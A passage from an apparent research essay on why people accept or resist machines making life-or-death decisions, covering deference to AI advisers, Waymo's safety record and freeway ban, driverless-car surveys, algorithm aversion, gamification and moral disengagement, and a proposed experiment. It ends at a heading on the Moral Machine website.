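These studies do not report whether the people who followed a machine also thought machines should have the authority to decide. The gap between stated acceptance and reliance therefore comes partly from comparing different people who answered different questions. Kahn and colleagues came closest to measuring both in one group. The cadets were more doubtful than the public that AI is more accurate than humans, and wrong advice misled them less often. At the individual level, however, trust in AI did not predict whether a person would follow its mistakes.

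Uncertainty is the best-supported explanation. People can give a pollster a general rule without facing a difficult case, but they turn to the machine when they face one and don't know the answer. In Holbrook's laboratory, participants who deferred to the robot started with an average confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who did not. The German participants delegated more when they doubted their own work. Neither experiment manipulated confidence, so people who doubted themselves may also have differed in other ways. This explanation also fits moral questions less well. One participant in the Moscow study said there was no single right answer, and treated that as a reason to ignore the AI.

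Time pressure is a popular explanation for why people defer to machines, but it has weaker experimental support. Participants in Holbrook's study saw the photographs only briefly but could take as long as they liked to decide, and they still deferred to the machine in most disagreements. The West Point cadets had only seconds to decide and rarely followed bad advice. The tasks differ too much for this to show that haste is harmless, and the volunteers in Georgia Tech's smoke-filled hallway were both hurried and apparently in danger. Speed may matter more in war. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that the American targeting system Maven gets information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Comparing the same task with and without a deadline would show how much time pressure changes reliance on machines.

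People may also see no conflict because they make the final decision. In Bigman and Gray's surgery study, most people wanted a doctor to decide after hearing from the machine, and Holbrook's participants had that arrangement. They could defer to the robot in two-thirds of disagreements and still truthfully say that a human made every decision. People may not notice the machine's influence, either. A participant in Moscow who had heard the AI's reasons said, "I felt that the authorship was mine". Tossell's cadets mostly explained their new answers by the number of lives saved or the duties of soldiers, and few wrote that they were following the assistant.

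Having the final say can't be the whole explanation, however, because about half of the German participants delegated even though they lost all control by doing so. But they were delegating a puzzle worth a little money, and people might be less willing to give up a decision about surgery. To find out, researchers would have to present the same medical case with the machine as adviser, as decider subject to a veto, and as sole decider.

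Requiring a human's final approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, criticise the Pentagon for leaving advisory systems out of its main policy on autonomous weapons. They reject the assumption that such systems preserve human judgement, because people have difficulty checking the recommendations independently when time is short. The Israeli results suggest that officers can remain sceptical of individual recommendations, but a machine also affects how many decisions they face. In an illustration by Shereshevsky, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. If officers approved 90 of the 100 but only a tenth of the machine's targets, they would have become far more sceptical but would still be ordering about 20 times as many strikes.

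## Driverless cars in daily use

Every passenger in a driverless taxi trusts a machine with their safety. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported in November that Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides more than half a million rides a week. This is probably the largest current case of the public delegating safety-critical decisions to a machine. People order the cars to get somewhere, and no game is involved.

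A Waymo car comes close to deciding alone. Remote staff can step in when it has problems, which is why Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, prefers to call it "highly automated" rather than autonomous. But nobody sits in the driver's seat, and remote staff are unlikely to be able to help in the last second before a collision. Passengers approve the trip but not the car's individual decisions, unlike participants in Holbrook's simulation, who approved every missile themselves.

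Half a million rides a week could come from 100,000 people who each ride five times, so the total shows how much people use the service but not how widely the public accepts it.

### The safety record and the freeway ban

By Waymo's own comparison, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Reimer cautions that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of those miles may have been driven by a different system from the one now on the road.

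The cars also did better than human drivers in an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, though by a smaller margin. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. The advantage varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, so a single national figure depends partly on where the cars do most of their driving.

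On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets for the second time that year. It had first paused them after similar incidents in May and gradually resumed them from late July. The company told Sataua that the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

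The ban is consistent with the crash figures. A car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash rate, although it may have put a road crew in danger. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025, so its overall record may be weak evidence of how safe its cars are on freeways.

### Fear has not fallen steadily

The American Automobile Association (AAA) asks US drivers every year how they feel about riding in a self-driving vehicle. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that in the 2025 poll, six in ten said they were afraid and 13% said they would trust the vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives the sample size as 888 and the 2022 trust figure as 15%. A four-point rise is about the most that sampling error could produce with a sample of that size.

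*American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (Insurance Journal, 2018) reported that the share of American drivers who were afraid had risen from 63% to 73%. Automotive Fleet reported that the share had fallen to 55% by 2022, then rose again to 68% a year later.

Other surveys don't show a general rise in acceptance either. A Gallup poll released in April 2026 found that more Americans than in 2018 expected driverless cars to be common within five years, but fewer were confident in their safety. The share willing to own one had not changed. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers had become less comfortable with fully automated taxis and private cars, but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. They also increasingly preferred technology that assists a driver. The study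 covered only licensed drivers who already knew something about vehicle automation, so having heard of the technology doesn't seem to be enough to reassure people.

Most of these surveys came before the insurance institute published its results in July 2026, and none could have measured a reaction to the November ban. But they cover years when Waymo was expanding and publicising its own safety figures.

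People may become more willing to use a service without liking it more. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that during 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo worsened, while the share who would consider using it rose. These figures only measure views of a brand, and people who would consider a ride may not take one. Still, the national AI surveys show a similar pattern, with use rising as opinion worsened.

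### Why riders are more comfortable

In February 2026, 71% of US adults expected to feel uncomfortable, or at best not very comfortable, as passengers in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, Pew). Among the 5% who had ridden in one, 40% were extremely or very comfortable with it, compared with 5% of those who had not.

Batur and Pendyala found a similar gap in *America meets the self-driving car*, a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. About 7% had ridden in a self-driving car. Nearly 72% of these riders would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala correctly call experience the strongest predictor of comfort, but it may not cause that comfort, since people who already felt comfortable were presumably more likely to book a ride.

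A table calculated from the published percentages can show how much of the gap this self-selection could explain. The figures are per 100 adults.

| | Have ridden | Have not ridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable riding alone | 5.0 | 19.5 | 24.6 |
| Neutral or uncomfortable | 2.0 | 73.5 | 75.4 |
| Total | 7.0 | 93.0 | 100 |

About 20% of comfortable people have ridden (5.0 out of 24.6), compared with 2.6% of the rest (2.0 out of 75.4). This whole gap could exist without any ride having changed anyone's mind, if comfortable people had been about eight times as likely to try the service. That difference is large but not implausible, since other differences between groups are similarly large. People with graduate degrees were almost six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education (18.1% against 3.1%), and adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely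 as those over 65. Riders were also more often men and well off.

Some of the gap between riders and non-riders probably does come from experience. A passenger who has watched the car stop for pedestrians for twenty minutes has seen behavior that a non-rider can only imagine. In AAA Oregon/Idaho's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern*, Matthew Conde, a public affairs director at AAA, describes his own ride and says he expects fears to subside as people try the cars. But Conde chose to take that ride, and people who choose to ride may already be less afraid.

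The wording of a survey question about experience can also widen the gap. Pew Research Center (2026) asked, "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", in the present tense. Someone who took one ride, hated it and never went back could reasonably answer no and be counted as a non-rider. Batur and Pendyala avoided this by asking whether people had ever ridden in one.

Even if riding in driverless cars caused the entire 51-point gap in comfort between riders and non-riders, it would have raised the national figure by only 3.6 points, because just 7% of adults have ridden in one. Polls can therefore stay flat or worsen despite millions of rides.

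Living near driverless cars might also increase acceptance of them. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that people in cities where Waymo operates accept driverless vehicles more than people elsewhere do. Familiarity could explain this, but Waymo did not choose its cities at random, and their residents may already have been more open to the technology. People can also remain wary when a service operates locally. A University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, reported in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), found that only 5% had recently used a driverless ride service and that most doubted its safety.

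A lottery would separate the effect of riding in a driverless car from self-selection. Researchers could recruit people who had never ridden in one, give free rides to half of them at random, and ask everyone the same questions a month later. They would need to count the winners who refused to get in, since leaving them out would reintroduce self-selection.

Riding in a driverless car doesn't seem to make people want to give up control. About three in four adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and riders wanted this as much as non-riders did. The same was true of community oversight of AI in transport. However, riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to think AI-powered transport more reliable.

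### The ethical opt-out

A driverless car may be safer than a human driver overall but still divide the remaining risk in a way its passengers dislike. In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but would rather not buy one. This is a social dilemma, because each buyer is safest in a car that puts its passengers first, but if everyone buys such a car, more people will die and everyone will be worse off.

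Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan argue in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* that people who dislike the ethics programmed into a machine can refuse to use it, and its benefits are then lost. They call this the ethical opt-out.

Some invented numbers show how it could cost lives. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths over a certain distance. A driverless car that always protects its passengers would cause 20, and one that minimises total deaths would cause 18. Half of all drivers would switch to the first car, but only 30% to the second:

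protective car: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60 deaths

death-minimising car: 0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × 100 ≈ 75 deaths

The car that is more ethical in theory leads to more deaths because fewer people use it. Bonnefon and his coauthors take no side on whether to adapt the program to the public or persuade the public to accept it, but they argue that either approach requires knowing what people find acceptable. People can also opt out of other systems, for example by leaving an organ donor register or electing judges who promise not to use sentencing algorithms.

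The chapter accepts that a car will almost never have to choose between its passenger and a group of pedestrians, but treats such dilemmas, which visitors to the Moral Machine also judge, as models of a real trade-off. Each manoeuvre shifts a little risk from one road user to another, and the effect shows up over millions of miles. One type of car might kill two pedestrians for every passenger, and another seven. Regulators have dealt with a similar trade-off before. Many banned "bull bars", the rigid metal grilles on the front of some vehicles, because the bars put pedestrians and people in other vehicles at too much risk.

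Current driverless taxis give people little reason to opt out on these grounds. Passengers are unlikely to know how a car distributes risk, and Waymo's figures show no sign that its cars protect passengers at pedestrians' expense, since injury crashes involving pedestrians fell even more than injury crashes overall. The 2016 finding also concerns what people said they would buy, and someone who would never buy such a car might still ride in one as a taxi.

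### Familiarity with AI and with being driven

Surveys by Horowitz and colleagues linked familiarity with AI to support for every autonomous technology they tested except weapons. In 2020, they scored familiarity from 0 to 5, based on whether people used AI at home or work, whether they used it to choose films or music, and whether they could answer two questions about it. High familiarity was associated with about 9% more support for autonomous cars than low familiarity, 10% more for surgery and 6% more for cyber defence, after adjusting for age, education, party and other traits.

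Using AI accounted for these links much more than knowing about it did. Scores on the knowledge questions did not predict support for any of the four technologies, although the researchers suspect the questions were too hard. The exception for weapons is also less clear than it appears from the overall score, because people who used AI at home or work were more supportive of autonomous weapons.

Experience of being driven by strangers was a stronger predictor of support. Among people who had never used ride-hailing apps before the pandemic, 42% supported autonomous cars, compared with 62% to 67% of those who had. The difference persisted after Horowitz and colleagues adjusted for demographic traits and familiarity with AI. They argue that ride-hailing passengers were already used to giving up control of the car, so they only had to accept a different driver.

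Their other tests of this idea gave it less support. People without a driving licence also leave the driving to others, but they were not reliably more supportive than licence holders (2.52 against 2.37 on a four-point scale), though there were only 123 of them. The researchers had also expected more support for autonomous surgery than for autonomous cars, because nearly everyone leaves surgery to somebody else, but they found no significant difference. They suggest this is because patients have no real choice about delegating an operation. Another possibility is that ride-hailing users like convenient new services, whether or not a person is driving.

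### Use as a rival to the game explanation

Growing acceptance of driverless cars may come from familiarity and reports of their safety rather than from game-like interfaces. A few people try a driverless taxi because it is convenient, most of them arrive safely, and they come to see the ride as ordinary. Other people see the cars pass without incident and hear that they crash less often than human drivers, and some then try one.

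Each step is plausible, but the evidence for some is weaker than for others. The gap between riders and non-riders fits the idea that using driverless cars makes people more comfortable with them, but researchers have not yet separated this effect from self-selection. The evidence that convenience matters is indirect and comes mainly from ride-hailing users' greater support. Accuracy strongly affected people's choices between two surgeons or two drones, so the cars' safety record should matter too, but national confidence has not followed it. According to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 53% of respondents in a March 2026 survey were unwilling to use driverless taxis, and 42% would still refuse if the cars were completely safe. If that second-hand report is accurate, proof of safety would win over only a minority of those who now refuse.

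This explanation also fits some machines better than others. Passengers can try a driverless taxi once and go back to human drivers if they dislike it, but patients can't try out a robot surgeon that way, and almost nobody outside the armed forces will ever use an autonomous weapon. Passengers also take the risk mainly for themselves, while an officer who delegates a strike to a machine puts other people at risk. Half a million rides a week are therefore poor evidence that the public is coming to accept machines that decide whom to treat or kill.

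The effect of a game-like interface is hard to isolate because playing also gives people experience of the machine's decisions. Someone who spends an hour in a game where a machine makes life-or-death decisions sees it make dozens of them, and may become more comfortable through repeated exposure, as a regular driverless taxi passenger does. A comparison group without the game would have to see the machine make the same decisions just as often, with the same results.

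## How a game might lower resistance, and what experiments show

Familiarity is only one way a game could make people more willing to let a machine decide. The full argument that games lower resistance has three premises. The first is that people resist machine decisions about life and death because the decisions feel grave. The second is that a game-like presentation makes the decisions feel less grave, or makes them rewarding. The third is that this change lasts beyond the game, so that people support policies or use machines they would otherwise have refused. All three must be true for the conclusion to follow. If the third is false, for example, players could hand one patient after another to a program and still not change their views on real hospitals.

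A game might lower resistance in at least five ways. It can be designed on the assumption that a machine will decide, so that players choose only how, as in the Moral Machine. Players can set aside their moral standards because the situation is make-believe. They can come to base their choices on points instead of reasons, which is a worry about Ukraine's points for drone strikes. Repetition can make the decision feel ordinary, and play can build trust in the machine. Psychologists have studied make-believe, repetition and trust, but mostly in laboratory experiments where no machine was making a moral decision.

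### Gravity as the source of resistance

If people resist machines because a decision feels grave, they should choose machines less often when more is at stake. Filiz, Judek and colleagues, in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, tested this with 143 students at a German university. Each student played a businessperson choosing whether an algorithm or human experts would provide one of six services. Three were serious: driving passengers, evaluating MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The others were matching people for dates, choosing recipes for subscription boxes and forecasting the weather.

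The odds were the same for every service. The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%, and a success earned the student €4. The student drew a card from ten playing cards to settle the outcome. Seven of the cards were winners if the student had chosen the algorithm, and six if the student had chosen the experts. Choosing the experts therefore reduced the student's earnings by 40 cents on average.

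For the serious services, 50.7% of students chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% for the trivial ones. That fits the premise, but there were only about 70 students in each group, so the true gap could be from about 4 to 36 percentage points.

The students had also rated how serious their service was, from 0 to 10. The serious services averaged 9.0 and the trivial ones 6.54. Across all the students, each extra point of seriousness lowered the chance of choosing the algorithm by 3.9 percentage points. The difference in ratings should therefore produce a gap of:

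(9.0 − 6.54) × 3.9 ≈ 9.6 percentage points

This is about half of the 20-point gap in the experiment, though the uncertainty in the 3.9 means it could be anywhere from about 1 to 18 points. Other causes may also have contributed. For instance, students may have been readier to use an algorithm where automation is common, as in weather forecasting. Filiz and colleagues acknowledge that the services also differed in complexity and in the moral questions they raised. They suggest varying the seriousness within a single service, such as scans for fatal and minor conditions. Earlier research doesn't settle the matter. They cite a study by Renier and colleagues in which the seriousness of an algorithm's error had no effect on aversion.

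People may also have reasons for resisting that a lighter mood would not change. Bigman and Gray's participants thought the machine had too little of a mind, and participants in Eriksson and colleagues' work found some uses of AI unnatural. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), a set of three experiments on financial and romantic decisions, treats delegation as giving up control in exchange for better outcomes. Someone who refuses to delegate because they want to keep control could refuse just as firmly in a game.

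Filiz and colleagues recommend that people advertising medical or investment algorithms use neutral words and avoid dwelling on general risks. This is a way to make a decision feel less grave without a game. If it works, a game might have the same effect because its designer left out details such as the patient's name or the family in the waiting room, rather than because people are playing.

### Gamified tasks at work

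Some people already recommend gamification as a remedy for algorithm aversion. The consultancy Eraneos, in *AI in Banks* (2024), recommends that banks win over reluctant employees with badges, rankings and competitions in which they collect points for using AI tools. Eraneos cites no trial in a bank. Rewarding people with points for using a tool would also probably increase its use whatever they thought of it, so higher use would be poor evidence that their aversion had gone.

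The nearest direct test is a laboratory experiment reported in Smeets and Roetzel's *The Moderating Role of Gamification in Reducing Algorithm Aversion* (2024), presented at the European Conference on Information Systems. Participants made decisions in workplace tasks with recommendations from an AI system. Smeets and Roetzel first examined whether algorithm aversion led to worse decisions through low trust in the AI, and whether technical competence changed this. They then analysed whether gamification reduced the aversion. According to the abstract, they identified countermeasures, and the title implies that gamification was one. However, the abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of any effect, so it can't be used to estimate how much a game might help.

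Even a large effect would be weak evidence about lethal decisions. The AI in this experiment only gave advice, and aversion meant giving its recommendations too little weight. People can learn to take good advice from a machine at work without agreeing that it should have authority over anything. A bad office decision usually wastes time or money, and few people object in principle to software that saves either. The resistance that Bigman and Gray measured persisted even when the machine succeeded, so a remedy for undervaluing accurate advice may not reduce it.

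Points seem to make people care about tasks that would otherwise mean little to them. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) describes an experiment with a leaderboard. Once it held a few names, participants began asking to repeat the task without pay so that they could move up. The paper defends losing points as a "reasonable proxy for low stakes risk", and it is sensible to limit the claim to low stakes. In a decision about who gets a ventilator, points might instead distract people from the stakes, and experiments on dull tasks cannot detect that.

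### Make-believe and moral standards

Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the mental steps people use to stop applying their moral standards to what they are doing. *Players' Moral Decisions in Virtual Worlds* (Melzer and Holl, 2020) lists these steps: people may justify an act by the cause it serves, compare it with something worse, give it a harmless name or pass responsibility to somebody else. They may also play down the consequences, dehumanise the victims or blame them.

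Hartmann argues in *The “Moral Disengagement in Violent Videogames” Model* that violent games supply many of these excuses. In his account, players know the characters are not real but automatically respond to them as if they had minds. Harming them for no good reason therefore causes guilt, which spoils the fun, so designers give players a cause to fight for and enemies who deserve to lose.

Some evidence that people respond this way comes from a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells participants to give another person what seem to be painful electric shocks. Slater and colleagues replaced the victim with a virtual character. Participants reported feeling that they were inflicting pain, although they knew this was impossible.

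A French television production also restaged Milgram's experiment as a game show. No matched group received the same orders outside a game, so the production can't show that the game made people more obedient. The studio, the audience or the presenter could have had that effect instead. The contestants were also obeying a person, and nobody asked them to let a machine decide.

Hartmann and Vorderer (2010), in *It's Okay to Shoot a Character*, tested which excuses reduce guilt. In one of their two experiments, players watched a scene set in a torture camp and then fought either as United Nations soldiers trying to free the prisoners or as paramilitaries defending the camp. The UN soldiers felt less guilty. Distorting how the game portrayed the consequences of violence made no difference. For the other experiment, the paper reports no effect from giving opponents a nonhuman appearance or making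 them blameworthy. But Hartmann later cited the paper as evidence that players felt guiltier when their opponents had done little wrong, so the effect of blame remains unclear.

Players who regarded the situation as "just a game" or "just an experiment" also felt less guilt. This seems to be the finding closest to the claim that a game lowers resistance, but it is probably only a correlation. The experiment assigned only the cause and the portrayal of consequences, so players apparently arrived at the "just a game" view themselves. Some may have felt little guilt for other reasons and explained it this way afterwards. The words "just an experiment" also suggest that the relief came from knowing nobody was hurt, and a solemn simulation with imaginary victims would offer the same relief.

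*Testing Moral Disengagement and Proteus Effect Predictions on Feelings of Guilt* (Huang-Isherwood and Peña, 2021) measured the effect of a just cause more precisely. The study randomly assigned 179 students to play either a police officer shooting at armed gang members or a gang member shooting at police. On a scale from 1 to 5, guilt averaged 1.90 for the officers and 2.51 for the gang members (d = 0.53). Both groups played a shooting game, so the difference came from the story. A government could tell the public a similar story about a real weapon without using a game.

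*A Conceptual Critique of the Use of Moral Disengagement Theory* rejects this whole line of research. Moral disengagement means misrepresenting a real wrong to oneself. The paper argues that the story in most video games misrepresents nothing, because it is as real or unreal as the violence in it, so a player who shoots a fictional villain is not making an excuse for harming anybody.

The claim that games lower resistance depends on this dispute. If Hartmann is right, players go through the same mental steps people use to excuse real harm, and a game-like screen could encourage those steps in a real decision. If the critique is right, players keep their moral standards and correctly conclude that nobody is suffering. A game-like screen would then be dangerous mainly when its users forgot that the patients or targets behind it were real.

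A drop in guilt also doesn't show that people would let a machine decide. These players were judging violence they had carried out themselves, and feeling less guilty could even make them less willing to delegate. Passing responsibility to someone else is one of Bandura's steps, and the puzzle experiment by Feier and colleagues tentatively suggested that a machine may be able to fill that role. A player who feels no guilt doesn't need to pass on responsibility and may prefer to keep the decision, since making decisions is much of the fun.

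### Moral choices during play

Violence in a game can still cause moral distress, which suggests that make-believe does not fully switch off people's moral standards. *Game Violence and Moral Distress* (Wagener and Melzer, 2024) reports an online experiment with 313 people in which watching a clip from a violent video game or reading a violent text caused more moral distress than watching a non-violent video. The experiment compared violence with its absence, not a game with a plain version of the same events, so it does not show whether the game format reduces distress.

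Players' decisions also tend to follow their convictions. In *Gut or Game?* (2012), which Hartmann summarises, Joeckel, Bowman and Dogruel had people play a modified computer game in which they chose whether to uphold or violate some aspect of morality, such as fairness. Players were more likely to uphold an aspect they cared strongly about, and otherwise chose either option about equally often.

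This result leaves open the possibility that a game could lower resistance. People who firmly believe that machines must not choose who lives would probably act on that belief in a game too. People who have never considered the question may have no such belief, so the layout of the screen or the wish to continue could determine what they choose. Many poll respondents may be in this second group.

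In *Kill or Spare*, 101 people played four chapters of Detroit: Become Human, a story-driven video game about androids, for around 55 minutes and faced up to 13 moral decisions. Some first read a moral description of their character, some an immoral one and some neither. Players in all three groups generally preferred the moral option. Time pressure made them choose it more often, which counts against the idea that the pace of a game makes people careless about right and wrong.

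The experiment had no group facing the same decisions outside a game, so it cannot show whether play made people less moral. The players also made the choices themselves, so a preference for sparing a character doesn't reveal who they think should have the authority to spare or kill.

However, strategy competes with morality in games. Melzer and Holl describe a study by Krcmar and Cingel in which players of Fallout 3 thought aloud as they made decisions. Of the considerations they voiced, 54% were moral, such as helping a town that felt like home, and 46% were strategic, such as helping a character for in-game money. If players of a triage game cared as much about winning, they could choose the more accurate program for the points, whatever they believed about machines.

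Melzer and Holl note that players may do something immoral for fun, for strategic gain or to try what they would never do in life, so a choice in a game is hard to interpret. Daniel Shafer, a media researcher, randomly assigned 83 players to one of three games with moral choices. Morally disengaged reasoning was strongly linked to the choices players made, but those who chose good and those who chose evil enjoyed the game equally, so players evidently didn't need to abandon their standards to enjoy it.

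Games can also make people think harder. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti, 2025) describes a tabletop role-playing game about digital privacy, played by ten people aged 21 to 66. The players appeared as themselves in a story about an online scam, while a researcher described each scene and played the other characters. Nobody could win or lose. The players kept diaries of their decisions and discussed them afterwards. One realised they had underestimated the risks of the public Wi-Fi they routinely used.

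De Ninno and colleagues attribute this reflection to the realistic scenes, the players' emotional involvement and the absence of winning conditions. The study had no comparison group, so the diaries and the discussion could equally have caused it. People might reflect just as much after discussing a news article for an hour and a half.

Some behaviour in the same game supports the claim that a game can lower resistance. One player let curiosity override caution and gave away an email address to see "what would happen next". Players could also consult ChatGPT, and one relied on it almost entirely to resolve technical dilemmas. Removing the score did not stop that player from handing much of the judgement to a machine. But the dilemmas were about passwords and phishing, and people commonly ask chatbots for help with those outside games too.

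### Repetition

A game might lower resistance through habituation, psychologists' term for a weakening response to something repeated. Players who see a machine make one life-or-death decision after another may stop reacting to each of them, and letting a machine decide may come to seem normal.

Grizzard, Tamborini and colleagues (2017), in *Repeated Play Reduces Video Games' Ability to Elicit Guilt*, tested part of this over five days. For the first four days, participants played the same violent game, some as United Nations soldiers and some as terrorists. The game caused less guilt as the days passed. On the fifth day, everyone played a new game as a terrorist, and those who had played as terrorists before felt less guilty than those who had played as UN soldiers.

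Grizzard and colleagues conclude that the loss of guilt carried over to a new game. But the players who had previously been UN soldiers in the game may instead have felt unusually guilty because they had just changed sides. Comparing both groups with people who had not played before would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the players only moved from one game to another, which is a much smaller change than moving from a game to a hospital.

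Grizzard and colleagues assigned people to play, so their study is better evidence than the comparisons between experienced and new players. Hartmann and Vorderer, for example, found less guilt among players who already knew the violent game. Those players may have been at ease before they started playing, just as passengers of driverless cars may have been before their first ride.

Guilt can also have the opposite effect. In a 2014 experiment by Grizzard and other colleagues, summarised by Melzer and Holl, players who felt guilty about what they had done in a game became more sensitive to moral issues. An early session of a triage game might therefore make people more uneasy about machine decisions, while a tenth might make them less uneasy. A single-session experiment could miss the later change.

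Getting used to one's own violence is different from getting used to a machine's authority. People who get used to shooting stop reacting to something they do themselves. Getting used to delegation means no longer noticing that nobody asked them, which guilt ratings don't measure.

### Trust built through play

A game could build trust by letting players learn how accurate the program is. A player makes a guess, sees the program's answer and finds out at once who was right. If the program is right more often over enough rounds, the player has a good reason to rely on it. Mistakes in a game also do little harm, so people can try delegating before they would risk it in a real decision.

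An earlier experiment by Filiz and colleagues, reported in *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience*, supports this account. Participants repeatedly forecast share prices and could use an algorithm that did much better than their own intuition. They had money at stake and received feedback after every round. Over time they judged their own ability more accurately and used the algorithm more.

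The participants learned this from repetition, feedback and payment, without a story or make-believe. So a triage game that raised trust might do so because it kept count of who was right, in which case a spreadsheet with the same count could work just as well.

Experience doesn't always raise trust. Kilburn and Jackson's conference poster *Algorithm Aversion Persists* (2025) found that prior experience lowered trust in decision aids, and that letting users customise the aid made no significant difference. Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing an algorithm err can also put people off it. The effect of experience presumably depends partly on how often people see the machine make mistakes and how much better they expected it to be.

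In a game, the designer controls how accurate the program is and how quickly players see the results of its decisions. A program that is right 95% of the time on screen may be right 75% of the time in an emergency department, and players who trusted it equally in both places would trust the real one too much. Real life-or-death decisions also rarely provide the quick feedback that makes learning possible. If a program gives a liver to one patient and another dies months later, nobody can check whether the reverse choice would have saved more life. Yet people can come to rely on a machine without learning anything about its accuracy, as Holbrook's participants did.

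### From play to policy

Hardly any of this research measured people's attitudes outside the game. Huang-Isherwood and Peña came closest. They asked students to rate, from 1 to 17, how much they agreed that carrying a gun made them feel strong, powerful and safe. The average rose from 5.45 before the shooting game to 6.79 just after it. It rose both for students who played as police officers and for those who played as gang members, with no reliable difference between the two groups.

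An increase of 1.34 points after 15 minutes of play suggests that playing a game can affect feelings about real objects. But no group answered twice without playing. The students gave their first answers online, on average about 20 days earlier, and their second in a laboratory, so the new setting or answering again could have contributed to the increase. Even after playing, the average student still disagreed with the statements, and nobody checked whether the change lasted until the next day.

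Feeling powerful with a gun is also different from wanting looser gun laws. The claim that games lower resistance to machine decisions depends on a similar step, from being at ease with those decisions on a screen to accepting them in law or in a hospital. People make that kind of distinction easily. For example, a chess player who regularly loses to a computer doesn't conclude that it should make decisions outside the game.

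### The missing experiment

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to a game-like or a plain version of a lethal decision and then measured whether they would let a machine make it. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Participants could watch a program decide which of two patients gets a hospital's only free ventilator. They would all see the same 20 cases, with the same survival estimates, outcomes and speed. In the game version, participants would earn points for each survivor, move up levels and see their place on a leaderboard. In the plain version, participants would read a sentence saying who survived.

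Afterwards, on a page without game elements, everybody would separately rate how acceptable it would be for a real hospital to use a program that decides alone, one that a doctor can veto, and one that only advises. Nobody would have to pick a patient.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For a difference of d = 0.3 between two groups, the usual formula gives:

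people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Huang-Isherwood and Peña say the same effect requires 75 people per group, but with that many, researchers would miss it more often than they found it.

A d of 0.3 is modest. It would remove a little under a fifth of the gap between a human driver and a program in Bigman and Gray's study, which was 1.60. If games have a smaller effect than that, they are unlikely to explain much about public opinion.

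These two groups would show whether the game raised acceptance of the program, but not whether it reduced resistance to machines in particular. Players might become more relaxed about any decider, human or not. Half the participants should therefore see a doctor make the same 20 decisions, which makes four groups. The test is then whether the gap between doctor and program is smaller in the game version. Because that comparison combines the random variation of four averages instead of two, it needs twice as many people in each group:

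people per group = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 350

That comes to about 1,400 people, fewer than in many opinion polls on AI. If the game made no difference in a sample this size, the result would rule out an effect much larger than 0.2.

Further versions of the experiment could identify the cause. One version could present the task as a game with a playful story but no points, as Lieberoth did with his board, to separate the effect of game framing from that of gamification. Another could be a serious simulation with Holbrook's precautions. If people accepted the program equally in that version and in the game, play would not be the reason. Ratings of how grave the decisions felt would show whether the game had made them feel less grave, but only an experiment that directly varied how grave the decisions felt could show that this changed people's minds.

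To test whether the effect lasts, the researchers would ask everyone the same questions again a month later, including people who had quit the game in disgust. They could also offer a choice with real consequences, such as whether a program or a panel of doctors should divide a donation between two medical charities. If players were more accepting on the day they played but no different from the others a month later, the game would have changed their mood but not their opinion of machines.

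## The Moral Machine website

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes fail. Millions of people have played it, but its makers did not design it to show whether playing changes people's minds about letting machines make such decisions. Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), from an idea by Rahwan, Bonnefon and Shariff. It opened on 23 June 2016, the day those three published their study of the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza recall that they intended it as "a mere companion survey" to that study, and that the site crashed half an hour after the launch because so many people visited.

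### Thirteen crashes

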